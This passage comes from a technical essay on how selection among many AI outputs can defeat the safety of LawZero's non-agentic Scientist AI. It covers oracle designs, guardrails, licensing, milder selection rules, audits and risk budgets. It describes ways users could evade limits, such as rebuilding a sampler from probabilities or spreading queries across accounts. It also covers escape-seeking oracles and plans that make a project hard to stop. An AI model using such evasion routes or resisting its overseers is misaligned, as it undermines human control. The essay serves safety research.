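The provider could avoid that problem by averaging over the theories itself and releasing only the result. The Predictor in the July 2026 paper already returns only probabilities. This would protect model averaging well, because every engineer would get the same estimate of a 40% risk of explosion, and the manager would have no collection of theories to choose from.

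Withholding LawZero's samples does much less to prevent selection among plans. Without access to LawZero's sampler, a company can get a thousand factory plans from an ordinary language model, ask the Predictor for each one's chance of success and build the winner. The best-of-n bound still holds, but the base distribution is now the language model's. Withholding samples could therefore push companies toward ordinary language models, which Bengio and colleagues trust less than their own sampler because those models imitate people.

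A determined user might even rebuild a text generator from the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues argue in the July paper that a good enough Predictor could, in principle, reproduce a language model's next-word predictions if asked suitable questions. A user could ask how likely it is that a document continues with a word from the first half of the dictionary, use that probability to pick one half at random, then split that half and repeat until one word is left. With 50,000 words this takes about 16 queries, so a 500-word plan takes about 8,000. Nobody has tried this on a Scientist AI, and an ordinary language model would need far less computation, but it shows that banning samples doesn't fully remove the ability to sample.

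Under this restriction, scientists would lose the system's hypotheses, which are one of the main reasons to build it. They might also lose its explanations. The July design can return the Explainer's statements along with a number so that people can check the reasoning, but those statements are also samples. A provider could reasonably release them if each came with its probability.

### Short lists and hidden answers

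Researchers proposed limits on an AI's answers well before LawZero existed. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a superintelligent oracle that wants to escape and knows at least one message that would lead people to release it. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no".

A list can also limit an outside selector, depending on who writes it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. If a funding agency has checked all twenty projects on its list, the winner will be a project it has checked. If the agency fills the list with a thousand projects from a language model, the oracle ranks them for it. The agency could do the same with an oracle that only answers "yes" or "no", by asking whether one project is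 more likely to succeed than another, keeping the better one and comparing it with the next. Finding the best of a thousand this way takes 999 questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognized that safe answers can be dangerous in combination. Suppose designers trust any message of up to five bits and ask two oracles for five bits each. Together the answers form one of 1,024 possible ten-bit messages, and nobody has established that all of them are safe. The researchers therefore advise verifying each answer before asking the next question.

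The oracle would choose a project from a short list, and both that project and a random one from the list would be funded. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better its choice did. LawZero could use the short list but not this reward, because consequence-invariant training rules out rewarding a model for what happens after people act on its answers.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, hides a small random share of its answers from everyone. An automatic system later compares each hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it has nothing to gain by manipulating them. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read the answer.

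In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. Hiding answers removes the oracle's incentive to mislead investors. But an investor who wanted the most profitable company would have picked the same one from either set of figures, because publication raised all the profits by the same proportion.

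The design makes mass ranking expensive. To train the oracle on whether medical treatments work, someone must test a treatment whenever the system hides the oracle's answer about it. If the system hides 1% of answers, a company that asks about a thousand treatments has to test about ten of them, whatever the oracle predicted. When an answer is hidden, the company also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

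*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the hypothetical world that the oracle uses for planning, so users get every answer. It also explains that freedom of wording is risky because an oracle that gives whichever answer is most likely to come true may find a wording that makes it come true. A selector can recreate this problem even if the oracle has no such aim. For example, someone who collects a hundred warnings about a bank and publishes the one most likely to prove correct after publication may well choose the one that starts a run on the bank.

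### Factual questions with no agents

LawZero's plan for public access limits what users can ask. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that access to the Scientist AI would need to be restricted and regulated, but they were optimistic that two constraints might be enough for a safe public version. Users could ask only in factual mode, the wording that the training data reserve for known information. They also couldn't ask how agents would behave, which would rule out asking what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD.

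These constraints would block the 2025 proposal's simplest agent program, which repeatedly queries the AI about what an agent would do next. They should also block the word-by-word method of rebuilding a text generator, because it relies on queries about what a person would write.

However, they barely restrict ranking. For each plan from a language model, the company can ask whether a factory built this way will open within twenty months. The question is factual and mentions no agent, but the answer depends on whether the board can cancel, so plans with the contract still get higher estimates. The delivery program could just as easily take ten possible emails from another model and ask, for each one, whether costs will be a fifth lower by December if the depot receives it.

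A broader ban could cover every question whose answer depends on what people do, but that would make the system much less useful. One of Fornasiere and colleagues' examples of a good question is whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions, which depends on how drivers and companies respond. Most questions in economics and public health also depend on what people do. The Guardrail also needs such forecasts, so a broad ban could apply only to outside users.

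### Screening by a second instance

Fornasiere and colleagues would use another instance of the Scientist AI to filter out queries that are forbidden or likely to cause significant harm. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues added that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the guarded AI may find ways around it.

Screening is most useful when a single answer is dangerous, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Selection is harder to catch because a thousand requests for factory plans contain nothing alarming, and the requests don't show what the user will do with the answers. A scientist who plans to average a thousand theories may send the same requests as a manager who plans to keep the most convenient one.

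With a record of past queries, the Guardrail could treat the five-hundredth similar request differently from the first. In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold supply this record when asking the Guardrail about a new query, so the Predictor needs no memory of its own.

The July paper also gives a reason to limit the total number of answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that many releases, each acceptable on its own, could add up to a larger risk. They suggest that a developer could divide a total risk budget among the releases over a limited period of use. The developer would first have to show how the separate risks combine. They measure risk in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. Suppose each release adds 0.01 and the increases add up. A thousand releases then add 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. To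 keep the total increase to 1, the developer would have to limit each release to 0.001.

A user can get around both the record and a cap by spreading her queries over many accounts. Stricter screening also stops more innocent users. If one user in 10,000 is ranking plans for a harmful purpose, and the screen stops 90% of such users and 1% of everyone else, about 99% of the users it stops will be innocent.

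### The incentive to get around the limits

People will try to get around these limits if selection is valuable enough, and Gwern argues that it usually will be. The first part of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is economic. Customers want results, and a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. Suppose the business owner takes 20 minutes to read a plan. If the system takes 20 minutes to write one, replacing her with a program doubles the speed. If the system takes one minute, replacing her makes the process 21 times as fast, so the incentive to replace her grows as the system gets faster.

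Gwern's example of advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help, is close to best-of-n. For some years, human players contributed a good deal by choosing among several moves that the computer suggested. By about 2007, their mistakes increasingly decided the games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. If the same happens when people choose among plans, limits that depend on a human selector will become harder to defend.

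The second part of the argument is that agents also learn better, because they can choose what to observe and compute. Researchers who check a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed trial would need. Similarly, a scientist who can base each query on the last answer will learn more than one who has to submit a fixed batch. This part of the argument is less certain, since today's language models got much of their knowledge from predicting fixed text. But if prediction supplies most of the intelligence, someone building an agent would want an accurate Predictor as a component.

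Researchers can have legitimate reasons to draw many samples. A cap of ten samples would have ruled out Land's puzzle solver, AlphaEvolve and AutoDS. A provider that refused such users would lose valuable work, and many of them could move to a competitor.

The plans themselves may include ways around the limits. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for a goal makes good use of all available resources, including the AI. If a company ranks plans by predicted success, the top plan might therefore involve opening fifty more accounts or connecting the Predictor to the company's email system.

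*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly explains that AI companies are interested in agents because agents make business sense and users want them. The book is a work of advocacy, but this claim is hard to dispute.

Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. That seems right, though limits can be useful without stopping everyone. A laboratory that has to open a hundred false accounts to rank a thousand plans can no longer do it by accident, and most laboratories would not take the legal risk for a slightly better plan.

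### Licenses and laws

The technical limits fail mainly against users who hide what they are doing, so a provider would need a way to hold users responsible. Bengio and colleagues called for laws and treaties in 2025 but did not design a licensing scheme. The strengths and weaknesses of the other limits suggest one.

The public could ask factual questions and receive averaged probabilities. Licensed laboratories could also draw samples if they declared how they choose among them and kept records for inspectors. The July paper already requires explicit, audited selection criteria inside LawZero's own Scaffold, and a license could extend that requirement to customers' programs. Inspectors can't tell a scientist who averages a thousand theories from a manager who keeps one by looking at their queries alone, but they could with these declarations and records.

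Inspection would be slow and expensive, and would favor large companies that can afford the paperwork. It also works only if the provider keeps control of the model. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights can draw a million samples on private hardware, with no cap, screen or license. Bengio and colleagues accept that regulations and treaties can reduce but not eliminate the risk that hostile actors will turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. They give this as one reason to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, which might be needed as a defense.

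## Making the selection step mild and checking it

A laboratory that has to declare how it chooses among samples could also agree to choose less aggressively. It would still draw many candidates and prefer those with high scores, but its scaffold would limit how much selection can raise any one candidate's probability. Several rules set such a limit without requiring a definition of harm.

### Picking from the top and stopping early

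The simplest change to best-of-n is to draw n candidates, keep the k with the highest scores, and pick one of those k at random. Each draw is returned with a probability of at most 1/k, and there are n draws, so no output becomes more than n/k times as likely as in a single draw. Picking from the top 100 of 1,000 candidates therefore makes an output at most 10 times as likely, the same limit as best-of-10. The limit is still 10 when picking from the top 100,000 of a million, whereas with best-of-n every extra draw raises it. For large n, this rule is a quantilizer with q = k/n.

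In the factory example, the contract that stops the board from cancelling appears in 87% of chosen plans when the user takes the best of a hundred, but in only 20% when she picks at random from the top ten. The milder rule loses some of the gain from selection. If scores are normally distributed, her plan will score about 1.7 standard deviations above average instead of 2.5.

Accepting the first candidate that meets a target is also quantilizing, so the density ratio depends on the target. If ordinary factory plans have chances of success spread evenly between 33% and 49%, a target of 45% accepts about a quarter of all plans, and 8% of the accepted plans have the contract. A target of 50% accepts only the 2% of plans with the contract. Raising the target by five percentage points therefore increases the density ratio from about 4 to 50, and the user gets no warning of this.

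Limiting the number of draws helps. With a target of 50% and a limit of ten draws, she gets a contract plan 18% of the time and nothing the other 82%. Getting nothing is useful, because it suggests that ordinary plans can't reach the target. She also has to fix the target in advance, because raising it after every success amounts to running best-of-n over all the plans she has drawn.

### Soft best-of-n

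Soft best-of-n, the softened rule mentioned earlier, picks among n candidates by this formula:

chance of picking candidate i = e^(β × score of i) / sum of e^(β × score) over all n candidates

With β = 0 the pick is uniformly random, and as β grows the rule turns into best-of-n. For scores between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues proved that

KL ≤ ln [ n / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−βR)) ]

The quantity in the square brackets is also an upper bound on the density ratio, because a candidate is most likely to be selected when it scores R and the other n − 1 candidates score zero. The table shows this bound for scores between 0 and 1.

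| Draws (n) | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 129 | 957 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 148 | 21,552 |

At β = 2, the rule can make an output at most 7.4 times as likely, no matter how many candidates the user draws. At β = 10, it is hardly milder than best-of-n for the first thousand draws.

These limits fail if the score has no ceiling. Take the business owner's spreadsheet bug, which adds at least $1 million to a plan's estimate. If β is set so that an extra $40,000 multiplies a plan's odds by e, an extra $1 million multiplies them by e^25, and the soft rule picks the affected plan almost every time it is drawn. Replacing each profit estimate with its percentile fixes this, because even a huge error can't raise a plan's score above 1. With percentile scores and many draws, the largest density ratio is also much smaller than the table's limit.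 It is roughly β, unless β is small.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret, which is how far the true quality of the chosen output falls short of the best possible. Let A be one divided by the base probability of the top-scoring outputs, and B the same for the outputs that are truly best. Then

regret ≤ √ε × (√A + √B) + 2R × √(½ × ln(1 + (A − 1)/n)) + ln(B)/β

Here ε, the paper's measure of the score's error, rises with β. The middle term shrinks as the user draws more samples. The last term is the loss from choosing softly, and it disappears in ordinary best-of-n. When the score has errors, some intermediate β can therefore give a better guarantee than best-of-n.

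But the guarantee is loose. If the top-scoring outputs and the truly best outputs each have a base probability of 1%, √ε must be below 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the bound rules anything out. If the top-scoring output is a disaster with a base probability of one in a million, √A is 1,000 and the bound is useless. The density ratio is more useful in that case, because at β = 2 the disaster's probability stays below 7.4 in a million.

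Aminian and colleagues tested the rule on answers from a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, and used another language model to judge their true quality. When a weak reward model scored the answers, quality fell at large n, but it fell less with softer selection.

### A penalty on large density ratios

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how well any selection rule can perform when the score is imperfect. Suppose the score's average squared error on unselected answers is ε². A squared error is never negative, so by the best-of-n bound, selection can multiply this average by at most n. The typical error on the chosen answer can therefore grow to √n × ε. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, that error can reach 0.1 with a hundred draws and 1, the whole scale, with ten thousand.

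Drawing too few candidates is also a problem, because the sample may not contain a good answer. Huang and colleagues proved that even at the best n, the shortfall that best-of-n can guarantee in general shrinks only with the two-thirds power of the score's error, ε. The best possible rule guarantees a shortfall proportional to ε. Making the score a thousand times more accurate would therefore shrink best-of-n's guaranteed shortfall by a factor of a hundred and the best rule's by a factor of a thousand.

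Their own rule reaches this optimum, up to a constant factor. It maximizes the average score minus b times the chi-squared divergence from the base distribution. In KL divergence, which averages logarithms, an output that selection has made a hundred times as likely counts as only 4.6. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so the same output counts as about a hundred, or fifty with the factor of one-half that Huang and colleagues use. The penalty therefore falls mainly on rare outputs that selection has made much more likely, where a scoring error does the most damage. The solution is simple:

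density ratio = (score − λ)/b if the score is above λ, and 0 otherwise

The constant λ is set so that the probabilities add up to one. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and b is 0.1, λ is 0.55 and the top output becomes 4.5 times as likely. The ratio never exceeds 1 + R/b, which is 11 here. The more common KL penalty of the same strength allows ratios of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

To apply the rule, a scaffold first draws a batch of candidates to estimate λ. It then considers candidates one at a time. It always accepts a candidate with the maximum score, accepts half of those that score halfway between λ and the maximum, and rejects any that score below λ. Extra draws improve the approximation without adding selection pressure, so a user with more computing power doesn't become a stronger optimizer. She still has to choose b, and the ideal value depends on the score's error and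 on how often the model produces good answers, neither of which she is likely to know.

Huang and colleagues tested their rule on school mathematics, harder mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and compared the rule with best-of-8,192. When Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini generated the answers and the weakest of four reward models scored them, best-of-8,192 did worse on the school problems than picking one answer at random, while their rule did about as well as random picking. On the harder problems, with a somewhat better reward model, their rule improved accuracy by 18.4% and best-of-n by 15.4%. With the strongest reward model on the school problems, best-of-n improved accuracy slightly more than their rule did, by 13.1% compared with 12.4%.

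Many of these differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison favored the new rule because the researchers tuned b but not n. They suspect that best-of-n did well because each answer was either right or wrong. Their theory also predicts that best-of-n will be close to optimal in that case.

In one comparison, the researchers returned the best-of-n answer whenever their rule had accepted none of the samples, which brings back the selection pressure the rule was meant to limit. Their published algorithm returns a fresh, unselected draw instead. A cautious scaffold should do the same or return nothing.

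### Finding the right strength

All these rules have a setting that somebody must choose. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing it by measurement. It also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. This makes an output at percentile u of the score (μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1)) times as likely, so the top output becomes μ + 1 times as likely.

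When scores are percentiles, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible KL divergence for the same average score. Best-of-n is already within about 0.02 nats, so the improvement is small. Its practical advantage over best-of-n is that μ can take any value, so a developer can set an average of 1.5 draws if two is too many.

The table compares five selection rules, each set so that no output becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before selection. Scores are percentiles, and the rules that need a large sample are given one.

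| Rule | Setting | Average percentile of the choice | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the top fraction | Top tenth | 95% | 2.30 |
| Chi-squared penalty | b = 0.02 | 93% | 1.80 |
| Best-of-n | n = 10 | 91% | 1.40 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 9 | 90% | 1.32 |
| Soft best-of-n | β = 10 | 90% | 1.30 |

A rare disaster with the top score is equally likely under all five, so if that is the main worry, picking at random from the top tenth is the best choice. Soft best-of-n changes the overall mix of outputs least.

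To choose the setting, Khalaf and colleagues' method HedgeTune takes a set of answers for which someone knows both the score and the true quality. It then finds the point at which slightly stronger selection would stop helping. For best-of-n, that is the n at which

average over u of [ quality at percentile u × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n − 1) ] = 0

Suppose an answer's quality equals its score's percentile, except that the top-scoring 1% of answers are worthless. The method then sets the number of draws at nine or ten, and the selected answer has an average quality of 0.81, compared with 0.49 for one draw and 0.36 for a hundred.

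In an artificial test, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made true quality fall as the score rose among the top few percent. Even when score and quality disagreed on only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned setting did about 10% better than best-of-n once there were around 50 or more draws. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where too much selection lowered quality, tuning avoided the loss. Where the small model's higher scores went with lower true quality across the whole range, the best setting was no selection at all.

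HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too strong. Suppose that answers scoring in the bottom half are good, those from the 50th to the 90th percentile are bad, those from the 90th to the 99.9th are good, and the top 0.1% are bad. The chosen answer is then good 60% of the time with one draw, 39% with three, 95% with fifty and 37% with a thousand. A developer who saw the fall and the recovery, and trusted the theorem, would expect more draws to keep helping. The theorem's conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but a developer would have to check that.

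Calibration also can't reveal harms that are missing from the calibration set. A set of 12,600 answers has about a 1.3% chance of containing a one-in-a-million disaster. For such harms, a limit on the density ratio is safer than a setting tuned on average quality.

### A guardrail inside the loop

A scaffold can also use the Guardrail to check candidates for harm. Bengio and colleagues set its threshold, α, in log-odds. With α = 0.1, the Guardrail allows an answer to raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.11%, or from 50% to 52%. The rule therefore allows the largest absolute increases where harm is already likely.

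Suppose 1% of candidates are harmful, and the Guardrail misses 1% of those and approves every safe one. About one approved candidate in 10,000 is then harmful. If harmful candidates score highest, the best of a hundred approved candidates is harmful 1% of the time, the best of a thousand 10%, and the best of ten thousand about 63%. Without the Guardrail, the user would reach 63% with a hundred draws. A check that catches 99% of harmful candidates therefore lets her draw a hundred times as many before reaching the same risk.

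A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A check with the same miss rate but independent errors would cut the 63% to about 1%. A second copy of the same Predictor would probably miss the same candidates, so it would add very little.

The scaffold can also limit the risk by ranking the candidates first, checking only the winner and returning nothing if the winner fails. The risk then can't exceed the Guardrail's 1% miss rate, provided that high-scoring harmful candidates are no harder to detect than others. With ten thousand candidates, the user would get nothing 99% of the time, because a harmful candidate would nearly always rank first. With ten candidates, she would get nothing about 10% of the time and a harmful candidate 0.1% of the time. The protection disappears if the scaffold tries the next candidate after each failure, or if the user restarts the run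 until something passes.

Ranking by estimated harm brings back the optimizer's curse. If a thousand candidates each have a 1% risk and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the lowest estimate will be around 0.1%. A scaffold that rejects anything above 0.5% will then approve that candidate, even though its true risk is twice the limit.

Rejections are also useful evidence. If the Guardrail catches 99% of harmful candidates, a run with a hundred rejections has probably let about one harmful candidate through. A scaffold could stop at that point and call a person instead of continuing until it finds a winner.

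### What an audit can check

LawZero's rule that selection must follow "explicit, audited criteria" is Requirement 5.19 in the July paper. It covers every selection step outside the Predictor, including decisions about what to release.

The requirement also covers self-fulfilling forecasts, like the two forecasts of bank failures in the checkpoint example. When either forecast would prove accurate once published, the Scaffold has to choose one, and it may choose the one with the lower predicted harm. This selection is mild because there are only a few consistent forecasts to choose from.

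The requirement doesn't limit how many candidates the Scaffold compares or how many rounds it runs. The criterion "rank by estimated harm and keep the lowest" is the same for ten candidates as for ten million, but a search over ten million is far more likely to pick one whose harm was underestimated. An auditor who checks only the criterion therefore can't tell how hard the Scaffold selects.

The missing information is easy to record. An audit could require a record of the number of candidates at each step, the selection rule and its setting, the number of steps, and every rejection and restart. An auditor can use these to work out the largest density ratio for the whole run.

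She can also test whether the records are true. For each of a hundred past queries, she draws one new candidate from the sampler, scores it and compares it with the one the Scaffold chose. If the Scaffold picked at random from the top fifth, as declared, its choices should score higher in about 90 of these comparisons. If they score higher in all hundred, the declared rule is almost certainly false, because under that rule this would happen in only about one in 38,000 audits. Best-of-1,000 selection would produce this result about 90% of the time.

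### A budget for the whole run

A run can be dangerous even if every step passes its check. Say three answers in a row raise the chance of harm from 0.10% to 0.11%, then 0.13%, then 0.20%. The increases in log-odds are 0.10, 0.17 and 0.43. A Guardrail with α = 0.5 approves all three, even though together they double the chance of harm.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a total risk budget for this problem in Remark 5.28. Even with a perfectly accurate Predictor, their safety argument requires the whole guarded run to stay within that budget, A_safe. A developer could enforce the budget with a fixed threshold for each release or a running total.

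In the example, the increases add up to the total of 0.69 because each one starts where the last one stopped. LawZero's rule instead compares releasing an answer with withholding it while the system continues to answer other queries as before, so those increases need not add up to the total. A developer could make them add up, at least for a sequence of answers fixed in advance, by measuring each release as if the system withheld everything afterwards.

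The same approach can cover selection. For example, suppose a company lets a scaffold plan and carry out a project in ten steps. The company wants to avoid ruin, which has a 1% chance of happening even without the scaffold. It sets A_safe at 1, which allows the odds of ruin to be multiplied by up to 2.7, for a total risk of about 2.7%.

Risks that the Guardrail detects and permits use up some of that allowance. If the threshold is a log-odds increase of 0.05 per step and the increases add up, ten steps add at most 0.5, which would raise a 1% risk to about 1.6%.

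As before, the Guardrail misses some ruinous steps, and one in 10,000 of the candidates it approves is harmful. If the selection rule makes no candidate more than r times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from the approved candidates, the chance of choosing a harmful one is at most r/10,000 at each step and r/1,000 over the ten steps.

The last part is harm that no single step causes. As in the earlier ten-step plan, a tenth of the possible steps make the project harder to stop, and those steps score highest. The Guardrail approves each one because it is harmless on its own, but ten in a row would leave the board unable to prevent the company's ruin. Without selection, the probability of ten in a row is one in ten billion. Selection can multiply that probability by up to r at each step, or up to r^10 in total.

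With r = 5, the budget works:

| Source of risk | Limit | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Background | None | 1.0% |
| Increases the Guardrail accepts | 0.05 per step | 0.6% |
| Ruinous steps the Guardrail misses | r = 5 at each step | 0.5% |
| Ten hard-to-stop steps in a row | r = 5 at each step | 0.1% |
| Total | A_safe = 1, or 2.7% | 2.2% |

At r = 6 the total could reach 2.8%, over the limit. At r = 10 the bound on the last risk is 100%, and the choice of rule starts to matter a great deal. Best-of-10 picks a hard-to-stop step all ten times in only 1.4% of runs. A random pick from the top tenth, the rule that looked best in the comparison of single choices, is the worst here. It picks a hard-to-stop step all ten times in every run, because the top tenth contains nothing else.

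The company gives up fairly little by staying within the budget. If step scores are normally distributed and add up, choosing at random from the top fifth at each step gives a plan that scores 4.4 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.9 for best-of-10. The company could also select harder at one important step and more gently at the others, as long as it recalculates both selection risks.

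The budget is reliable only if the company measures the share of harmful candidates and the Guardrail's miss rate inside the loop, because the mix of candidates changes from round to round. The company also has to decide when a run ends. Bengio and colleagues leave the resetting of budgets between runs to future work. If the company starts a new project every week with a fresh budget, and each adds 1.2 percentage points of independent risk, the added chance of ruin over a year is about 48%.
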